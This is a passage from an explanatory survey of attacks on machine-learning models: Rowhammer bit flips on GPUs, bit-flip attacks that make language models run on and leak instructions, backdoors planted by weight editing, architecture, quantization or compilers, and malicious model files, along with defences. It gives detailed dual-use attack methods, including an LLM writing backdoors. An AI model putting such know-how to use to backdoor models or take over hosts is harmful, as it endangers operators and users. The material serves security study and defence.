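This helps keep the text fluent. The search temporarily treats each bit as a number between 0 and 1 so that it can use gradients to lower the end-of-sequence probability over the whole answer. It then tests the most promising flips on the real bits, keeps the one that produces the longest answers, and repeats.

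In simulations on ten models, one to four bit flips made 90% to 100% of answers reach the limit of 2,048 tokens. In Llama-3-8B, one flip lengthened answers from an average of 260 tokens to 2,048 on all 100 test prompts, although the search for which bit to flip had used only four prompts. Most models' answers became five to ten times as long. One model's answers less than doubled in length because they already averaged 1,117 tokens.

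The attacker needs the model's weights, but doesn't have to send any more prompts once the bits have changed. Other customers then pay for the extra tokens. In several cases, the runaway answers also revealed the model's confidential instructions.

Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, target the routers of mixture-of-experts models. They found that the router picks some experts much more often when the model is about to stop:

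stopping score = how often the router picks the expert at the end − how often it picks the expert elsewhere

The attack flips three bits in the routing parameters of each high-scoring expert so that the router rarely chooses it. To find these bits quickly, the researchers save the router's inputs from one run of the model and recompute only the router's choices for each possible flip. The search takes about 16 seconds per expert.

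The paper's average increase of 5,912% in output length comes from switching experts off directly rather than flipping bits. In simulations on Mixtral, attacking 37 experts with 111 bit flips made answers about 26 to 51 times as long on three tests but only 1.5 times as long on a fourth. Accuracy on news classification fell only from 84% to 80%. The increases in length were even larger on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but its accuracy on a sentiment test fell from 92% to 2% or less, so the attack was not well hidden. Lin and colleagues assume full knowledge of the weights and did not test the attack on real hardware.

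Under both attacks, answers still end at the operator's token limit. Software that detects repetition could end some runaway answers sooner, but Lin and colleagues warn that it would also interrupt legitimate repetitive text. Bit flips can also slow other kinds of model. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that alters the parameters an object detector uses to remove duplicate boxes.

### Making the model harder to corrupt

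Besides protecting the memory, developers can try to make the model itself less sensitive to bit flips. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from researchers who were proposing attacks and may not have tried hard to find the best settings for each defence.

Quantization protects well against accidental bit flips, since no flip can turn an 8-bit weight into a huge number, but it protects much less against flips chosen by an attacker. Rakin and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips their attack needed. Almalky and colleagues broke four 4-bit language models with between 1 and 24 flips.

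When Guo and colleagues restricted SBFA to a model's 8-bit weights, a single bit flip succeeded in 11 of 14 cases. It succeeded in all 14 when they could also change the parameters that the quantization software leaves in floating point, such as biases. These parameters make up a tiny share of the model, so an operator could give them extra protection with little overhead, but this would not be enough because 11 of the attacks succeeded without changing them.

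Weight clipping forces every weight back into its layer's original range before use. For the 16-bit linear classifier, it would cut the altered weight from 6,550 back to 0.1, undoing the damage. The attacker could respond by flipping signs, because −0.1 is within the range. With mid-grey pixels, each sign flip lowers the score by 0.1, so changing the decision on the image that scores +2 would take just over 20 flips instead of one. SBFA keeps the altered weights within the range, so clipping can't undo its flips. Against BitHydra, clipping reduced the share of answers that reached the token limit from 99% to 79% on one model, but had almost no effect on two others.

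Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, which might make a planned flip less effective. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned three models before attacking them with BitHydra, and 81% to 94% of answers still reached the limit.

Robust training, which exposes the model to bit flips as it learns, has also had disappointing results. Rakin and colleagues adapted adversarial training by including the loss after one harmful flip in every batch, but the network was no harder to attack. They suggest that with about 93 million bits to choose from, some will remain vulnerable however many the training covers.

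Developers could instead protect only the most sensitive weights. When Guo and colleagues barred SBFA from changing the most vulnerable part of a Llama model, they still found 18 flips elsewhere that each broke it. Protecting the output layer against TFL raised the number of flips needed on Qwen3-8B from 3 to 17 in the 8-bit version, but only from 4 to 5 in BF16. Almalky and colleagues also needed more flips each time they protected the weights found in the previous round. Needing more flips could make a physical attack harder, because the attacker has to find a usable memory cell for each one.

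## Producing bit flips in real memory, and protecting against them

Most of the bit-flip experiments described so far changed the bits in software. On a real machine, an attacker usually can't write to another user's memory and needs a physical fault such as Rowhammer to flip the bits.

### Why rapid access flips bits

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip must activate a whole row to read any bit in it. The charge slowly leaks away, so the memory controller has to keep refreshing the rows. In GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, it refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

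Each activation also makes cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates one row thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell nearby may lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite bit. The program accesses only its own memory, so ordinary access permissions don't stop it. A cell normally flips in only one direction because it can lose charge but not gain it. Charge represents a 1 in some cells and a 0 in others, so a chip has flips in both directions.

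Newer memory is easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that the number of row activations needed to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

Since DDR4, memory chips have included a defence called target row refresh. The chip tracks the rows that programs activate most often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. It can track only a few rows at once, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the row they are using to flip bits. However, activating the decoys takes time, which leaves fewer activations for that row.

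### What an attack on a model needs

The attacker must run a program on hardware whose memory also holds the model. The published attacks on graphics processors (GPUs) all assume this, and none works through prompts alone. The attacker must also find a memory cell that flips in the right direction and get the victim's software to store an important weight there.

In 16-bit format, the linear classifier occupies about 2,000 bytes. On a card with 16 vulnerable cells per gigabyte, only about one block of that size in 30,000 contains such a cell, and the flip must also hit an important bit. The attacker therefore has to influence where in memory the classifier is stored. In principle, they can find weak cells in their own memory, then release a block containing a suitable one just before the victim's program allocates memory.

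*DeepHammer* (2020) was the first full demonstration of this on a processor's main memory. The attacker shared a machine with the victim and flipped several bits in each quantized image network. Accuracy fell to roughly that of random guessing in networks of 12 designs, within minutes of the start of the online attack.

### From model weights to the whole machine

GPUs were harder to attack because they take longer to fetch data from memory and refresh it more often. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar overcame this in 2025 by running many memory accesses in parallel. They searched four banks (separate sections of a memory chip) on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and found eight bit flips.

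They then attacked five image networks with 16-bit weights, sharing the card with the victim in alternating time slices. Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to less than 0.1%. Two others landed on fraction bits and had almost no effect. The researchers tried up to 50 placements per network, which took about half an hour, but eight placements were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of the original accuracy. None of the eight flips could hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

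In 2026, researchers targeted page tables instead of weights. A GPU uses these tables to translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. A bit flip in one entry can redirect the attacker's program to a different part of memory. If that part holds another of the attacker's page tables, the program can rewrite its own translations and reach all the memory on the card.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access to steal secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and to read a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in a library that networks use for arithmetic, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights. Finally, they gained full control of the host computer.

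Two other teams' attacks reached the host computer the same month. One, GDDRHammer, gave attackers access to both GPU and CPU memory (Sims, *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*). The other, GeForge, caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card (Хакер, *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia*, 2026). Both attacks work only if the computer has its IOMMU turned off, the unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. It is off by default in BIOS settings (Schneier, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*). GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because it corrupts data that the GPU is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver trusts.

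All these attacks flipped few bits compared with attacks on processor memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, traced this to the decoys. Earlier attacks generally activated the decoys as often as the damaging row, so that row received only about 16,000 activations per refresh period. Even the weakest cells on the A6000 need about 12,300 to flip, so few did. GPUThor activates the damaging row about 110,000 times per refresh period, far more often than each decoy.

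The table compares the two methods on four cards, with four banks tested per card and error correction off. The last two columns give the time needed to gain read and write access to all memory.

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Time, GPUHammer | Time, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
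| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

If vulnerable cells were spread evenly at the A5000's rate, more than half of all memory blocks the size of the linear classifier would contain at least one. An attacker would still need to flip a useful bit, but would have far more locations to choose from.

### Cards and memory types without flips

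Many cards have shown no flips in these tests, including several with GDDR6.

| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and 3060 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40 and the RTX Ada workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | None | A30 |
| HBM2e | None | A100 |

HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is the stacked memory in most data-centre accelerators, so the last two rows matter most to large AI services. The results are encouraging but don't show that HBM is immune. Earlier laboratory tests produced flips in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not many more than it takes to flip bits in the A6000. The A100's memory also has error correction inside the chip, which can hide single flips from a tester. An attack that fails today may also succeed with a better access pattern. Attacks on the A6000 produced eight flips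 in 2025 and more than 57,000 a year later.

Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor tested the H100 or newer data-centre accelerators. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) relays a report that a takeover can still work on the A100. The GPUThor paper claims only that the A100's error correction would not stop a takeover if someone could flip three bits close together, which nobody has done on that card.

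### How error correction handles one, two and three flips

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. A small version protects four data bits with four check bits. Number the first seven positions 1 to 7, with data in 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in 1, 2 and 4. The memory sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
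- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. If the data is 0000, all eight stored bits are 0. When the memory reads the bits back, it adds the numbers of the failed checks to locate an error. It also tests whether the total number of 1s is still even, to tell one flip from two.

| Flipped positions | Failed checks | Total number of 1s | Response |
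|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 5 back, which restores the data |
| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | Even | Reports an error it cannot correct |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | Odd | Flips position 4 and reports a successful correction |

With three flips, the pattern looks like a single error in position 4. The attempted correction adds a fourth wrong bit, and the program receives 0111 instead of 0000 without warning.

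The workstation cards behave the same way on a larger scale, apparently with one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. ECC stopped the earlier GPU attacks because they never produced two flips so close together. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within such 16-byte groups across the four cards.

The GPUThor researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't allow it. The Next Web's statement that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on therefore goes beyond the evidence. In the A6000 test, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 detected errors, one every hour, and one silent corruption over four banks. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate of one detected error every two hours, from a test of a single bank.

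A detected error is also harmful because it ends every program on the card and forces a reset, so an attacker can keep interrupting a model without changing its answers. Lin and colleagues estimate that these interruptions would make a cloud machine unavailable for almost a quarter of the time. Within 18 hours, their card had used up the spare rows in one memory bank and flagged itself for replacement. Newer data-centre GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it.

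The researchers also took control of the host with ECC on. The silent corruption let them do this even with the IOMMU on. They could also use errors that the card detected, because it keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one, but this attack required the IOMMU to be off. Preparation took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

ECC remains a strong obstacle to changing a chosen weight directly. The attacker needs three flips within the same 16 bytes, and the A6000 test found only one such case. If ECC detects a double flip, the damage doesn't last, because the reset clears the damaged copy of the model. But an attacker who controls the host can write any weights they like, without having to find a memory cell that flips in the right place.

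### Separating users and refreshing more precisely

Cloud operators can prevent attacks on other customers' data by keeping each customer's data in separate memory banks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory among users along its physical channels, and its confidential-computing mode gives each customer whole cards. Time-slicing doesn't protect customers this way, because each customer's data stays in memory while others run. Software can also make it harder for an attacker to get a victim's data placed in vulnerable memory, by assigning physical memory at random or waiting before it reuses a released block, though both may reduce efficiency.

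Better refresh schemes address the fault itself. Refresh management gives the memory extra time to protect neighbouring rows after heavy activity. Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter, so an attacker can't hide a busy row among decoys. Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system using either scheme when they published GPUHammer in 2025. The GPUThor paper suggests that refresh management in some GDDR6X chips may help explain why those cards showed no flips. A driver update can't add either scheme to existing memory chips.

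On the A6000, ECC took up about 6% of memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Stronger codes that correct several flips would need more space and bandwidth, and nobody has yet measured how well they would work against GPUThor.

### Checking a model while it runs

Rowhammer changes the copy of a model in memory and leaves the file on disk intact, so checking the file's signature doesn't detect the attack. The operator has to check the copy in memory.

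The simplest check is a checksum. For the 8-bit linear classifier, the operator could store the sum of all 1,000 integers and recompute it regularly. Flipping a weight from 100 to −28 lowers the sum by 128, which reveals the change. An attacker who can flip a bit in another weight might raise the sum by 128 again and avoid detection. A cryptographic hash would still reveal the change, because finding different weights with the same hash is practically impossible.

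Any complete check has to read all the weights. A typical language model also reads nearly all of its weights to produce a token, so checking before every token could double the memory traffic. Operators can check every few minutes instead, but users may receive corrupted answers between checks.

LM-Fix, a tool published in 2025, reduces the overhead by running a short test input through the model and using hashes to look for unexpected changes. With a 200-token test, it detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multi-bit flips, and it slowed the model by about 1% to 7.7%. It then repairs the affected part, which was more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model in its developers' tests. Fast recovery is especially useful against flips that make a model write endlessly, because the model wastes computation until it is repaired.

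A test input can miss a dormant backdoor, such as the linear classifier's corrupted corner-pixel weight, but a hash of the weights would reveal it. After GPUBreach's attack on the arithmetic library, the weights still match their hash, but a test that uses the library should give the wrong result. An operator therefore needs both checks to catch both attacks. The reference values should also be kept on another machine, because an attacker who has taken over the host could alter them or turn off the checks.

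### NVIDIA's advice before and after GPUThor

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA told customers to turn on system-level ECC, citing the researchers' finding that it stopped the attack. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips use it automatically. In its *GPUHammer* notice, AMD also pointed customers to ECC on its GDDR6 cards. The advice was sound for the attacks known at the time, but many users didn't follow it. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out cards with ECC off by default.

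NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, summarises it for its members. NVIDIA advises customers to keep using ECC, but not to treat it as complete protection. It also advises them to enable the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how users share cards, and choose data-centre products where they need more assurance. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA said the same attack patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested.

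Following the advice on the IOMMU is worthwhile because it blocks the demonstrated route from detected double flips to the host, and those flips made up 94 of the 95 errors in the A6000 test. It did not block the route from the remaining error, a silent corruption. Monitoring is also incomplete, because the card reports a triple flip as a successful correction and its counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

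### How practical the attacks are

The risk is greatest on a GDDR6 workstation card that several customers share with ECC off. On the four cards that GPUThor broke, any customer who can run ordinary GPU programs could work out the attack for that card model and then gain access to all memory in about a minute. The researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November 2026, which would remove much of the preparation. With ECC on, an attacker may need days to prepare and is likely to cause errors that an attentive operator would notice, although crashing the card takes only hours.

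A card with a single tenant is safer only if the tenant controls what runs on it. The Next Web points out that downloaded models, software packages and sandboxed AI agents all run code on such cards. Rowhammer could let that code escape from a restricted account and take over the host. An attacker whose code already has permission to change the model does not need a memory fault.

The danger currently looks much smaller for large commercial services. Their customers usually send prompts rather than GPU programs, and nobody has published a Rowhammer attack on the high-bandwidth memory of a data-centre GPU. When Sims wrote about GDDRHammer, there were no reports of Rowhammer attacks outside research. An attacker would probably find it easier to corrupt such a company's model by tampering with files or software than by disturbing the charge in memory cells.

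## Tampering with model files, architecture and compiled code

An attacker who can alter a model before it reaches the machine that runs it doesn't need to cause a memory fault. Developers often publish a trained model as files in a public repository. Other people download the files and fine-tune the model, quantize it or convert it to another format. A compiler then turns the result into instructions for a particular chip. An attacker can change the model at any of these steps, and the next user may check only that it still scores well on a few tests.

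### Editing a few weights

Researchers first developed model editing to change facts that a language model has learned. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) traced such facts to certain middle layers and introduced ROME, a method that replaces a fact by editing one weight matrix in those layers.

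The method treats the matrix W as a lookup table. The list of numbers k represents the subject, and W·k represents what the model has stored about it. To store v instead, the editor computes:

W′ = W + (v − W·k)·uᵀ, with u chosen so that u·k = 1

For the edited subject, W′·k equals v. For any other input k′, the output changes by (v − W·k) times u·k′, so a good editor chooses u so that u·k′ is small for ordinary inputs.

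Suppose someone wants to lower the linear classifier's score for one image from +2 to −1, and all images consist of random pixels. If they subtract a multiple of the image from the weights, the scores of other images also fall by about 2.25, because any two such images overlap heavily. If they first subtract the image's average brightness from each of its pixels, other scores typically change by only about 0.1. No weight changes by more than about 0.02.

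A backdoor edit has to work whenever the trigger appears, whatever the surrounding text. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) computed one from 15 examples. It made GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, label every test review containing the trigger "tq" as negative. The edit took two minutes and changed about 2% of the parameters. Accuracy on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5% to 44.3%, whereas fine-tuning on the same examples cut it to 33.4%. The trigger still worked every time after further fine-tuning on 67,349 clean examples, and 89% of the time in a larger model.

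Li and colleagues had to choose the layers and derive the formula themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, left that work to DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model. They asked it to make three small models label positive reviews as negative whenever a trigger symbol stood alone at the end of the prompt. In 18 runs, the edited models mislabelled 99.2% of positive reviews with the trigger. A run cost $1.74 on average and took 16.5 minutes. In one run, DeepSeek Flash edited a single neuron, changing 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion parameters.

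The edits did little damage to other answers. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 percentage points, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 0.9 points. The largest fall in mathematics accuracy, 6.25 points, came from the only run that edited a middle layer instead of the last one.

The editor's first attempts raised error rates on strings similar to the trigger by 25 to 55 points, and several rounds of revision cut the increase to less than four. But edits developed on short business reviews still raised errors by about 9 to 10 points on longer film reviews. Total accuracy can hide such changes because newly wrong answers and newly correct ones offset each other. On one model's clean reviews, about 46 of roughly 4,000 answers changed on average, but accuracy changed by only 0.09 points.

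*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports similar edits to small image classifiers. These edits changed 0.02% to 0.11% of the parameters, while planting the backdoors by fine-tuning changed more than 96%. Small edits can also make a model waste computation, as in the SkipSponge attack.

### Paths added to the architecture

A cautious user can discard the downloaded weights and retrain the same architecture from scratch. This removes any backdoor in the weights, but not one in the architecture. Suppose an attacker adds a term to the linear classifier's formula:

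s = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b + 10,000 · max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 1.9)

The new term is zero unless pixels 1 and 3 are almost white and pixels 2 and 4 are almost black, which happens in about four random images in a million. The complete pattern adds 1,000 to the score, so the classifier outputs "positive" whatever else the image shows. Retraining can't remove the term because the term contains no trainable weights, nor does it adjust the other weights to compensate, because the term is zero on nearly all training images.

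Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They added a path from the input image to a late layer of an image network, using fixed operations that respond strongly to a tiny checkerboard. To test whether the backdoor survived retraining, they reset all the weights and trained the network on a different task, recognising celebrities' faces. The checkerboard still cut accuracy to the level of guessing, and in the published example the network labelled every face "Will Smith". The same procedure completely removed two weight-based backdoors.

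The attacker couldn't choose that answer, because it depended on how the later layers had trained. The design also needs a direct path from the input with no trainable weights on it, which a reviewer can look for. However, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a user study in which reviewers noticed an added component only 37% of the time.

An added path can also break the separation between customers whose requests share a batch. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added operations to a language model that copy data from one request to another when a prompt begins with a trigger. The attacker can receive another customer's answer or replace it with one of the attacker's choosing. A third version steers the model's internal values. When applied at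 the most effective layer, it made three models repeat the other customer's prompt in 93% to 100% of tests. The attacker can't choose whose request shares the batch, so the attack suits indiscriminate theft better than spying on a particular person.

### Models that change when converted

An attacker can choose weights that behave well only until quantization rounds them. Suppose the operator will round the linear classifier's weights to the nearest 0.02, and half of the weights are positive. The attacker changes 250 of the positive weights from 0.1 to 0.0899 and the other 250 to 0.1099. Their average hardly changes, so the classifier still works. Rounding turns the first group into 0.08 and the second into 0.10. This lowers the score of a mid-grey image by 2.5, which is enough to change the classification of an image that scores +2.

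Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, did this to language models in three steps:

1. Train the model to misbehave.
2. Quantize it, and record the range of original values that round to each stored number.
3. Train the unquantized model to behave well again, keeping every weight within its range.

The published model passed ordinary tests, but its harmful behaviour returned when users quantized it. In experiments, the quantized models wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker had chosen or refused harmless requests.

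Adding small random noise to the weights before rounding can disrupt the attack. In the linear classifier, the noise would push about half of each group over the nearest rounding threshold, so the two groups would average about 0.09 and 0.11 and the score would recover. An attacker can respond by keeping the weights further from the thresholds. Testing the quantized model is therefore essential, but the tests reveal a problem only if they cover the behaviour that changed. An accuracy test would catch the linear classifier's 2.5-point shift, but could miss a language model that writes insecure code.

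A malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a clean model. The ImpNet attack inserts a trigger detector while the compiler translates the model's graph of operations. The source model contains nothing suspicious, and the compiled model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

An unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Compilers change calculations to make them faster, which usually alters the results very slightly. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) uses these differences to build models that behave normally before compilation but respond to a trigger afterwards. Across six models and three unmodified compilers, the trigger worked 100% of the time after compilation.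 The paper also found triggers of this kind in 31 of 100 real-world models that nobody had deliberately altered.

### Files that run code when opened

Loading a malicious model file can give an attacker control of the computer before the model is used. Many older PyTorch models are saved with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call almost any function, so loading a pickle file from a stranger is as risky as running a program from them.

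Childress and colleagues list a hijacked software component in test versions of PyTorch in December 2022 and malware in models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, in February 2024. A year later, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two more Hugging Face models whose pickle files connected the victim's computer to an attacker's. The files used an unusual kind of compression and were deliberately broken after the malicious part, and the repository's scanner failed to flag them. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones still ran before the error stopped the load. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode meant to prevent this. In April 2025, its developers disclosed a flaw, fixed in version 2.6, that let a crafted file run code even in that mode.

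Scanners also raise many unconfirmed alarms. According to Childress and colleagues, Protect AI's Guardian scanner checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some alarms were for suspected architectural backdoors, including one in the public file *SoccerTwos.onnx*. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them, so the figures are a poor estimate of how many models are malicious.

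### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that better scanners can't catch every backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

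Their first construction works for any model but hides the backdoor only from someone who sends queries. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key creates signatures and a public key checks them. The attacker adds a checker that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who can read the model may still see the checker.

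The second construction hides the backdoor even from an examiner who has all the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g and b are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker picks a secret key k and draws every g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

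cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every unit changes sign, so the answer flips. Detecting the altered g values is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

The proof doesn't cover networks whose hidden layers are trained, as nearly all modern ones are. It also describes what happens as models grow, so it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor in a particular small model would escape detection. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. The key flipped 86.9% of answers in a model with 64 inputs, and better settings raised this to 99.8%. Six statistical tests found no sign of the backdoor, but the largest model had only 128 inputs, and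 the researchers did not try to design a test specifically to expose it.

The backdoor may also give its owner little advantage. In Collins and colleagues' tests, a random key flipped about 49% of answers, so an attacker without the real key could usually succeed within a few attempts. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than those the key produces.

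Their own construction works in deep networks with a fixed random first layer, and no detector can reliably find it, even with unlimited computing power. But it has a different effect, making very different inputs produce almost the same output. It also needs whole-number inputs and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends provably undetectable backdoors to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The trigger worked on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one whose weights contain added random noise. Anyone with the original file can still see that the weights changed. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also covers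 language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the cryptography it needs far from practical.

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, and Goldwasser and colleagues propose a form of randomised smoothing for this. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and the user may not know how large that change is. Fine-tuning is less dependable because, as they also prove, an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it had not changed.

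### What signatures and other checks prove

Tests can't rule out every backdoor, so users also need to know who made a model and what has happened to it since. A developer can sign a cryptographic hash of the model's files, so that the signature check fails if even one bit has changed.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the secret key signed exactly these files. The model may still be unsafe, because a developer can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned, and a dishonest developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor. Anyone who steals the key can sign anything. The signature covers only the files that were hashed, so signed weights may come with unsigned code. Users also need to get the public key from a source they trust, because an account name is weak evidence of identity. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks showed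 that attackers could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and publish models under them.

Quantizing or compiling a model changes its files, so the developer's signature no longer matches. A provenance record can link the two versions by listing the hashes of the original and converted files and the exact tools and settings used. If the conversion is reproducible, someone else can repeat it and check that the result is identical. This exposes a converter who secretly altered the model, but two people who use the same malicious compiler will get the same backdoor. Repeating the conversion also can't reveal weights designed to become harmful when rounded, because an honest conversion gives the same result. A record of training would also have to include the random numbers used, because Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor changes only those.

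Safetensors, a common replacement for the pickle file format, stores weights and a short description of them but no executable instructions, so the weight file can't run code when someone loads it. The format doesn't remove backdoors in the weights themselves, and some repositories supply separate Python code for the architecture that the user still has to trust.

Graph inspection can prove that some kinds of tampering are absent. Küchler and colleagues' checker numbers the customers in a batch and tracks whose data can affect each value in the calculation. It stores only the lowest and highest customer number for each value. If they differ, the model has mixed data from at least two customers. The checker proved that 361 of 1,680 public model files keep customers' data separate, found leaks in 269, and reached neither conclusion for the other 1,050. All the leaks came from a quantization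 operation that sets its scale from the whole batch. They appear to be unintentional and may be hard to exploit. Each proof applies to only one set of input sizes and doesn't rule out a backdoor that affects only the attacker's own request.

Hardware attestation extends the checks to the machine that runs the model. The processor hashes the software and model it loads, then signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A customer can compare the signed hash with the expected one to confirm that the server loaded the approved files. The comparison doesn't show that those files are harmless, and a hash taken at loading can't reveal bits that flip in memory afterwards.

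Customers also can't introduce attestation on their own. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for language-model services and found that every cryptographic or hardware protection against a dishonest provider needs the provider's cooperation. A customer who buys access through a reseller may be unable to verify even which model is answering.
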